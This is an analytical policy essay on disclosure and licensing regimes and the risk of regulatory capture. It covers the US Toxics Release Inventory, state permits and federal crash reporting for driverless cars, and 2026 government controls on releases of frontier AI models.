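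## Pollution reporting under the US Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory requires American factories that handle toxic chemicals to report every year how much they release. EPA publishes the figures for each named plant, unlike NASA, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and removes their names. The inventory sets no limit on releases and doesn't require plants to get approval, although other laws impose limits and permits. An established firm therefore can't use it to have a rival refused approval. The likelier danger is corrosive capture, in which industry weakens the rules or their enforcement.

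### What a plant reports

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed about 4,000 people. According to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), it emerged a month later that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. In 1985 another leak there sent dozens of people to the hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the inventory.

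A plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and makes, processes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals the amount is 25,000 pounds for making or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses. By 1 July the plant sends the EPA and its state a separate Form R for each chemical. The form lists how many pounds the plant released into air, water and land the year before, and how many it shipped elsewhere, recycled or treated.

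Facilities need not measure most of these figures. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described plants that calculate them by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy ALL4, also lists air tests, wastewater samples and waste-shipment records as sources.

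According to GAO, EPA posted individual reports about three months after the deadline and a checked version the following spring. Anyone could search them by ZIP code, chemical or industry. For 2005, 23,461 plants filed nearly 90,000 forms covering 4.5 billion pounds of releases and disposal.

### The stock market's reaction in 1989

EPA first published the inventory's figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) measured how investors reacted by calculating abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return predicted from its usual relation to the market. A share that normally moves in step with the market but falls 0.5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent has an abnormal return of −1.5 percent. On the day EPA published the figures, companies in the inventory had negative and statistically significant abnormal returns, equivalent to an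 average loss of $4.1 million each. Nearly three-quarters of the reported pollution came from publicly held companies, so the stock market could react to most of it. Newspapers and magazines were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that companies whose shares fell most on the day the inventory was published later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Comparing companies within an industry rules out causes that affected all of them, such as a new emission standard. But the fall in share price may not have caused the cuts. These companies may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to cut, or have been responding to pressure from neighbours and inspectors, who could read the same figures.

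Cohen (2001) was cautious about the explanation. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* cites studies of spills and prosecutions in which share prices fell by about as much as the expected fines and clean-up costs, with no further loss for a damaged reputation. If the same was true in 1989, investors were anticipating regulation, and disclosure worked partly because officials had other powers. Local pressure probably mattered too, since emissions fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* reports that large rural plants, and plants far from their headquarters and sister plants, are less likely to respond.

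### Four ways to weaken a disclosure rule

Publication cost companies money, which gave them a reason to want less of it. An industry that cannot control entry can still press for changes to four parts of a disclosure rule:

- which plants and chemicals it covers;
- the threshold below which a plant need not give figures;
- the methods plants may use to estimate their releases;
- how thoroughly officials check the figures and punish false ones.

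All four can change while the law still requires publication. Like the timing rules in the 1933 securities law, they are technical enough that few voters will notice the changes.

### Missing industries and exempt chemicals

The inventory at first covered only manufacturers. The EPA added several heavily polluting industries, including mining and electricity generation, for releases from 1998 onwards, and published their figures in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found that this raised reported pollution by as much as 800 percent in some places, although the plants had already been polluting. Mining companies, which have consistently reported the largest releases since, were absent from the inventory for its first decade.

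The omission does not prove lobbying, since Cohen lists other reasons for leaving out polluters, such as the cost of reporting and the difficulty of getting reliable data. He also notes that a company can improve its own figures by outsourcing a dirty stage of production.

PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, show how an exemption can make a reporting rule ineffective. A 2019 defence law added many of them to the inventory, but a general exemption let plants ignore a chemical that made up only a tiny share of a mixture, which is how many plants use PFAS. *EPA Requires TRI Reporting of Small Concentrations of PFAS*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that EPA received 92 PFAS forms from 45 plants for 2021, out of 75,890 entries for all chemicals. EPA (2023) ended the exemption for PFAS.

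The same defence law keeps adding PFAS to the inventory automatically, including nine for 2025 and one for 2026, and Congress left officials little room to shorten the list. EPA (2026) presented the latest addition as a gain for transparency.

A separate PFAS rule lacks that protection. In 2023 EPA ordered companies to report on PFAS they had made or imported since 2011, at an expected cost of nearly $1 billion. The Biden and Trump administrations both postponed the reporting, according to National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule*. In November 2025 EPA proposed several exemptions, including for low concentrations, imported articles, by-products and impurities. A year later it still planned those exemptions, which it expected to save industry 3.4 million hours of work. Companies had to start reporting by 31 January 2027 at the latest, but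 the article predicts another delay.

### The short form of 2006

Since 1995, a plant whose releases and other waste contain no more than 500 pounds of a chemical has been able to file a two-page Form A, which names the chemical but gives no quantity. EPA enters the midpoint, 250 pounds, in the database. In December 2006, the agency raised the limit to 5,000 pounds of total waste, of which no more than 2,000 pounds could be releases. It also let plants use the form for persistent poisons such as lead and mercury if they released none.

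GAO found from EPA's internal documents that a staff working group had considered a 5,000-pound limit and dropped it because it would damage the inventory. The EPA offices that relied on the data then approved a draft without the limit, but senior EPA managers put it back because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) preferred it. EPA received more than 100,000 comments on its plans, about 30 of them supportive, and lowered the limit for releases to 2,000 pounds.

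EPA defended the change on the grounds that the lost detail would cover only 0.14 percent of the pounds released nationally. GAO calculated that 22,200 of nearly 79,000 detailed forms could disappear, and that 3,565 plants would no longer have to report any quantities. Both calculations can be right because a few very large plants account for most of the pounds, but residents care about the plants near them. One fuel depot in Los Angeles County could have stopped reporting quantities for all 13 chemicals it released into the air, including benzene.

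GAO's count is an upper limit, as GAO acknowledged. Plants had filed about 10,500 of those long forms even though the old rule already allowed the short one. The other 11,700 were newly eligible. Plants had used the short form in about 54 percent of eligible cases, and at that rate the public would have lost about 6,300 additional long forms, or 8 percent.

The episode meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the agency made a milder version of a change that its staff had judged would harm the inventory. There is little evidence that industry caused the shift, because the documents suggest that OMB did. OMB did cite trade associations when it insisted on high estimates of the paperwork for persistent chemicals, and EPA complained in a memo on a related dispute that "OMB is outcome-oriented". But the biggest polluters had little to gain. The National Mining Association told EPA that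 the rule offered its members little or no benefit, since they tended to release too much to qualify.

The people who used the data brought about the reversal. Twelve state attorneys general and EPA's scientific advisers had objected to the plan, and Senator Frank Lautenberg was one of three senators who asked GAO to investigate. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009), a law firm's alert, names him as the author of the provision in a March 2009 spending law that overturned the rule. EPA restored the old limits the next month, so the looser rule affected only the data for 2006 and 2007. The limit was still 500 pounds in 2026. Researchers, states and local groups had nearly twenty years of published figures to defend, and they won a kind of fight that Stigler's theory suggests scattered neighbours would lose.

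### Paperwork and small plants

The case for the short form rested on relief for small businesses. Filling in a form takes about as long whether a plant handles a little of a chemical or a lot. GAO set out two estimates of the time required, one that OMB had approved and a later one by engineers working for EPA. For a plant reporting a single ordinary chemical for the first time, they give these hours:

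| Task | OMB-approved | Engineers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the plant must report | 4 | 2.5 |
| Learning the rules | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| Calculating releases and filling in the form | 67.6 | 9.5 |
| Keeping records and submitting | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 111.1 | 40.5 |

EPA's estimate of the savings from the 2006 rule implies a labour cost of about $38 an hour, so the first report would cost between $1,500 and $4,200. Small plants pay more per pound of chemical, except those with fewer than ten employees, which pay nothing. But a few thousand dollars is unlikely to stop anyone from opening a chemical plant.

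In *Toxics Release Inventory*, Logomasini (2010) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives estimates of the programme's total cost of up to nearly $1 billion a year and considers the burden unreasonable for some firms. EPA's own figures imply about $200 million, since it valued 3 percent of the reporting hours at $6 million. Companies have a better argument about trade secrets. One company official told Cohen that he had used public data on emissions and permits to work out his own firm's production process to within a few percentage points.

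### Did pollution fall as much as the reports?

Reported releases fell by 54 percent from 1998 to 2023, while the economy grew by 74 percent. Plants can lower their figures by polluting less or by changing how they estimate. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of solvent and calculates that 97,000 pounds left in its products, so it reports 3,000 pounds as released. If it raises its estimate of the amount in its products by 1 percent, its reported releases drop by about a third, to 2,030 pounds, even though its actual releases have not changed.

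De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. The monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, small workshops and other sources outside the inventory, so a mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported.

Their second test avoided some of that difficulty. In many sets of numbers that range widely in size, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Where the monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, accurate plant reports should have followed it too. Reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for those two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't distinguish deliberate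 misreporting from careless guessing, because a manager who writes "5,000 pounds" every year also distorts the digits. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues later applied the same law to lead reports in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) and found that the reports had become more accurate.

Even where releases really fell, disclosure may have contributed little. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, linked the inventory to plant-level data on petroleum refineries and concluded that the reductions there were largely a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries are among the most heavily regulated plants in the country, so disclosure may have had more effect elsewhere.

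### Who checks the figures

According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for suspicious reports by searching for sudden large changes, identical quantities in several parts of the form for more than two years, and figures that differ significantly from those the plant gave other EPA programmes. These searches can catch carelessness, but they would miss a plant that understates its releases by the same proportion every year on every form.

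Companies can also overstate their emissions. ProPublica found what looked like dangerous emissions in the inventory, investigated because there had been no public outcry or enforcement action, and learned that the figures were false. No company gains from exaggerating its own pollution, so poor checking is a better explanation than capture. Poor checking also means that alarming figures can remain on a public website without anyone acting on them.

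By the time of EPA's *2019 TRI National Analysis* (2022), the agency had taken more than 3,400 enforcement actions over the inventory since it began, or roughly a hundred a year for more than 20,000 reporting plants.

Enforcement of pollution law in general has since weakened. Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, reports that the agency has retreated from protecting clean air and water. This could make disclosure less effective if investors and managers respond to published figures partly because they expect officials to act on them.

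The inventory remains public, unlike the surgical stapler reports that the FDA once kept from surgeons, but readers now have less help in interpreting it. Neighbours can't judge how dangerous a chemical is from the number of pounds released, and Cohen warned in 2001 that publishing emissions without information about risk could draw attention to the wrong plants. For decades EPA also published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities used to hold polluters to account. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the 2026 estimates are missing.

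## Driverless cars under state permits and federal crash reporting

Driverless cars in the United States are subject to both licensing and incident-reporting rules. California and some other states decide whether a company may run cars with nobody at the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, doesn't approve cars before sale, but since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A single incident can therefore test both sets of rules, as a crash in San Francisco did in 2023.

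### California's permits

California legalised testing with a safety driver in 2012, and in 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finished rules for testing and deploying cars without one. A company needs a separate permit for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which opens the cars to the public. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that companies must now drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage and submit a "structured safety case" for their hardware, software and operations.

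The law requires the DMV to approve deployment once it finds that the company has met the rules and shown that its cars are safe. It can't refuse on the grounds that a city already has enough robotaxis (driverless taxis), whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse an airline for a similar reason.

A company needs a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers commercially. According to *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a driverless car bill by the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, the company must first hold the DMV's deployment permit. It must also file a passenger safety plan and quarterly data on its trips. In July 2026, only Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had full commercial permission.

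Another analysis of the same bill, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received permits to test without a driver, and three to deploy without one. Entry barriers could explain the drop from 58 to 36, but so could the cost of mastering the technology. The number of companies under the nationwide federal crash-reporting order has also fallen, from about 114 to 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

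### Lighter rules in Texas and Arizona

Texas and Arizona require much less of companies than California does. A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a state permit if the cars were insured, registered and able to obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law made commercial operators obtain state authorisation, which they do mainly by declaring in writing that their vehicles meet the conditions. Arizona also relies on a company's written statement, plus a plan for how police should deal with the cars. Both systems are closer to registration than to California's review, although Texas officials can suspend an authorisation.

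California nevertheless seems to have the most driverless cars. Companies had reported 1,352 crashes there by June 2026, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation interprets these counts as a sign of where the cars operate. The counts are a poor measure of danger without the number of miles driven. Waymo alone was giving more than a million rides a month in California by September 2025.

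The permits probably slowed Waymo down at first. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, but CPUC did not let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The city's transportation authority had asked CPUC to refuse, citing emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco had closed by November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on the same day.

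Other differences between the states make it hard to isolate the effect of the rules. Waymo is based in California, where large, rich cities may make a slow permit worth the wait. Weather matters too, since Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. Tesla launched its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, where it is based, and NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

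Trucks give a clearer comparison. The Robot Report's *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state* (2026) notes that driverless trucks were gaining ground elsewhere while California still kept them out. The California DMV opened the way for them only in April 2026, and it requires 500,000 test miles at each stage. Truck drivers had an interest in the delay. In 2024 their union, the Teamsters, supported a bill to require a person on board every heavy driverless vehicle, which the governor vetoed. AJOT, a trade journal, describes the union's aims as protecting "good union jobs and public safety". The bill fits Stigler's account of groups seeking control over substitutes, but the union's later lobbying does not show that it caused the original exclusion.

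### What companies must report

NHTSA's order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. California's permits do not cover Level 2 systems, so the federal order applies to far more cars.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires a company to report a crash if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a lawsuit or news story it has not verified.

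- Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.
- For automated driving systems, they must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and report most lesser collisions by the middle of the next month.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. A company may ask the agency to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened, so readers can learn that a crash occurred without learning why.

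NHTSA estimates that 110 companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with its crash-reporting order. That is about 175 hours each, or roughly a month of one employee's time, which is unlikely to keep any company out of the industry.

NHTSA has also acted on the reports. It said the data had influenced ten investigations and nine recalls, according to Reuters' *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes* (December 2024). Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who studied the reports, told NPR that most of the crashes she saw involved Teslas (*Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes*, 2025). The reports helped NHTSA build the case for a 2023 recall in which Tesla added safeguards to keep Autopilot drivers attentive.

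### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met state officials the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

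NHTSA also met with Cruise on 3 October, but a technical fault stopped the video before it showed the dragging. That afternoon Cruise filed a crash report that left out the dragging, although it was required to describe what happened after the impact. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

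After a three-month investigation, the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed technical trouble, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found no intentional deception. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted filing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million.

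Because the cars needed a permit, DMV could take them off the road 11 days after receiving the full video, without first proving a defect or a crime. The federal report took longer to have an effect, but it gave prosecutors a written account from Cruise to compare with the video. DMV learned about the full video because Cruise had to deal with several agencies that talked to each other. A company could more easily hide information from a single regulator.

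The DMV showed Cruise no favour, so the episode is better described as concealment by Cruise than as regulatory capture. It still helped an incumbent, Waymo, which lost its main rival in California when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop developing robotaxis. There is no indication in the official accounts that Waymo sought the suspension.

### Tesla and the order of 2025

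By January 2025 Tesla had reported more than 1,600 crashes under the federal crash-reporting order, over four-fifths of all reported crashes involving driver assistance. Reuters, citing two people familiar with its executives' thinking, reported that Tesla despised the order. One of them said executives had concluded they would need a change of administration to get rid of it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. Trump's transition team advised dropping the order, which it called "excessive" data collection, though Reuters could not establish whether Musk had influenced the advice. A trade group for most other large carmakers had also called the order burdensome.

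Musk supported licensing in the form of a single federal approval process to replace the states' differing rules, but his company opposed disclosure.

Tesla's complaint that the figures are misleading is partly justified. Suppose one maker's cars drive a billion miles with driver assistance on and crash 1,000 times, and the maker learns of 900 of those crashes because the cars send data wirelessly. Another maker's cars drive 100 million miles with driver assistance on and crash 150 times, but the maker learns of only 30. The first maker reports 30 times as many crashes, although the second maker's cars crash 50 percent more often per mile. NHTSA warns against using the data to compare companies. Several companies could also report the same crash, and driver assistance and automated driving were mixed up in some NHTSA records.

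Publishing mileage would correct much of the distortion, unlike abolishing the reports. But in 2026 NHTSA declined to collect mileage under the order, saying that the order was an early-warning system not designed for comparing companies and that more data would add to the burden.

In April 2025 NHTSA narrowed the order instead of repealing it.

- The deadline for the most serious crashes went from one day to five.
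- Companies no longer had to duplicate each other's reports or file updates when they had nothing new to say.
- Automated cars' minor crashes became reportable only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000, unless the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
- A Level 2 crash no longer counted merely because a vehicle needed towing.

The estimated paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Ending duplicate reports saved time with little loss of safety. The change on towing is harder to justify. NHTSA argues that "fender bender" reports seldom help its investigations, but a car that needs a tow truck usually has worse damage than that. Tesla, which files most Level 2 reports, probably gained most from the change. Officials had also narrowed coverage and raised thresholds in the pollution inventory.

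The evidence of motive and access is unusually good here, and the rules moved in the direction Tesla wanted, though not far. In 2026 NHTSA refused a request to drop Level 2 systems from the order and a request from the carmakers' trade group for a longer deadline. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Tesla may well have influenced the details, but no public document shows how NHTSA chose them, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, proof that the industry caused the shift.

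### Waymo's freeway ban

Driverless cars can make dangerous mistakes without crashing. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had driven into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo's recall filing described more than a dozen such incidents. The rides resumed in July. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

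On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, so the federal crash-reporting order would not have required a report. NHTSA had decided in May not to add near misses to the order. It learned of the earlier incursions only because carmakers must separately report safety defects.

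Until April 2026, DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Under its new rules, it can also limit the company's area, road types, hours or number of cars. A regulator that must choose between shutting down a business and doing nothing has a reason to delay, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse. The new powers let DMV keep Waymo off freeways while more than 1,000 of the company's cars continued to operate on Los Angeles streets.

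The ban also led Waymo to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Riders in states with lighter rules therefore got some of the protection and inconvenience of California's rules.

The ban is evidence against corrosive capture because DMV acted against the state's dominant operator. It may still reduce safety. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and if that advantage holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face more risk. The public would blame DMV if a robotaxi hit a road worker but not for any extra taxi crashes, so DMV officials have the same reason to be too cautious as the officials who enforced the blue-sky laws.

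### The 2026 law on emergency response

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to stop for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) cited the power cut in support of SB 1246, a bill it sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028.

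Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the main duties California places on these companies. They must immediately send technicians to cars that block traffic or emergency access, and their remote drivers must work in the United States. Cities and counties may seek up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. California has also added a disclosure rule to its licensing regime, which requires companies to give the DMV quarterly records of incidents and response times and requires the DMV to publish summaries for each company.

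The developers of driverless cars did not actively support the bill, and their trade association opposed an earlier version, arguing that it conflicted with the DMV's new rules. They won some changes. The earlier version required one remote worker for every five passenger cars. Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000, so it could have needed as many as 600. Legislators had removed the ratio by July.

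Another clause would have favoured Waymo by requiring a manual override that emergency crews could use to move a stalled car. Waymo's cars already had one, but the robotaxis that Amazon's Zoox was building had no steering wheel. The July version let companies shift a car into neutral remotely instead, which reduced Waymo's advantage.

Police, firefighters and gig drivers supported the bill; the drivers compete with robotaxis and rallied for tighter control of them, according to SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026). This resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the people with money at stake were workers outside the regulated industry. The July version would also have let companies hire outside technicians only from firms with at least 50 technicians. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this minimum "seemingly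 arbitrary" as a safety measure, since a small towing company might be closer to the stalled car.

Federal law could remove much of this state oversight. NHTSA says its policy on automated vehicles aims to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and witnesses at a California Senate hearing warned that a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, could end states' authority over driverless cars. The California DMV's 2026 rules require companies to keep sending it crash reports even if NHTSA ends its own crash-reporting order. A federal law that overrode state permits might also override that requirement.

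## Government permission to release frontier AI models

California publishes the conditions a driverless car company must meet to get a permit, but developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no such list. American law does not require approval before a release, yet in June 2026 the federal government forced two models off the market, and in July it decided when a third could go on general sale. The government first used this power against one of the largest developers, although critics had warned since 2023 that AI licensing would protect those companies.

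### Proposals and objections in 2023

When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate in May 2023, he proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back smaller companies. A high threshold would have exempted smaller companies at first, but any company about to catch up with OpenAI would have needed a government licence.

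Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement, possibly including licences. They also acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture.

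The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They wrote that training a given model gets cheaper every year, so officials would have to police ever more developers. They also warned that licences would concentrate the market, and that if thousands of products ran on a few models, one flaw could affect them all. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point about competition in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023), written for the Brookings Institution.

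The objection that licensing can't stop dangerous developers conflicts with the objection that it protects incumbents from competition. If training becomes cheap enough for dangerous developers to evade licensing, it won't keep competitors out for long either, and incumbents will lose the extra profits it gave them. Both objections can still be right if the firms that licensing keeps out are mostly those that obey the law.

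### An awkward fit with drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, who had modelled the FDA's drug approvals, and Carson Ezell compared the regulation of frontier AI with that of drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as licensing that requires a minimum of experiments, and found four ways it fits frontier AI badly.

- The product is hard to define. A pill has the same formula ten years after approval, but developers keep updating a model and customers connect it to new tools.
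- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, so it is unclear what a trial should measure.
- The harm can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model that helps a hacker hurts people who never used it.
- Several companies share the work. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the result.

Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving their tests. The problems also matter for capture because officials have more discretion when nobody agrees what the product is or which test it must pass. Carpenter's earlier model implies that these officials would be quicker to trust developers they already know.

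### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House drafted an executive order in response. An early version would have made vetting before release mandatory, and a later one would have had the government ask developers for access to their models for up to 90 days.

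Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that companies wanted a limit of 14 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president to warn that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and the White House pulled back. Trump signed a new version on 2 June with a limit of 30 days, down from 90.

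The signed order, which the government published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement.

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
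3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under another clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also understood that the order would cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability, not every new version of an existing model.

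The lobbying is clear evidence of influence, and it pushed towards weaker review. It was corrosive capture only if a competent review takes more than 30 days, and nobody has shown that it does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised the signed order.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its publicly sold model Fable 5 and the restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

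Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers would do the same. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

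Commerce lifted the order on 1 July. According to the department's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next developer learned little about what would satisfy the government.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Altman told customers that the government had asked for this instead of the open launch he had planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model broadly.

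### The framework nobody outside can read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August and then sued. The government first released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who received them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

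On 30 October the Trump administration refused to release anything more, despite an agreement made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 others are messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners that could use a model early.

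The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and said it had drawn the list of partners from developers' confidential customer lists. Keeping the questions in a hacking test secret is easy to defend, because developers could train for a published test and attackers could learn from it. That argument doesn't obviously apply to the rules for notice, deadlines or appeals.

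### Licensing without a licence

No law prohibits the release of GPT-5.6, so it did not legally need a licence, but analysts have called the new arrangement licensing in practice. Days after the order to Anthropic, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that a developer now needed the government's permission. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

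Adam Conner makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. No single step creates a licensing regime, he argues, but the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. The order to Anthropic made the request to OpenAI hard to refuse.

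A government that has shut down one product without warning can get other developers to wait for approval without issuing another order. Suppose a developer loses the same amount for every day its model is off general sale. Waiting for approval kept OpenAI's model off general sale for 12 days. Releasing at once risks an order like the one Anthropic received, which stopped general sales for 19 days. Counting only those days, waiting is cheaper if the chance of such an order is above 12/19, or about 63 percent. But a sudden shutdown also drives customers away. If that loses the developer another 30 days' revenue, waiting is cheaper at any chance above 12/49, or about 24 percent.

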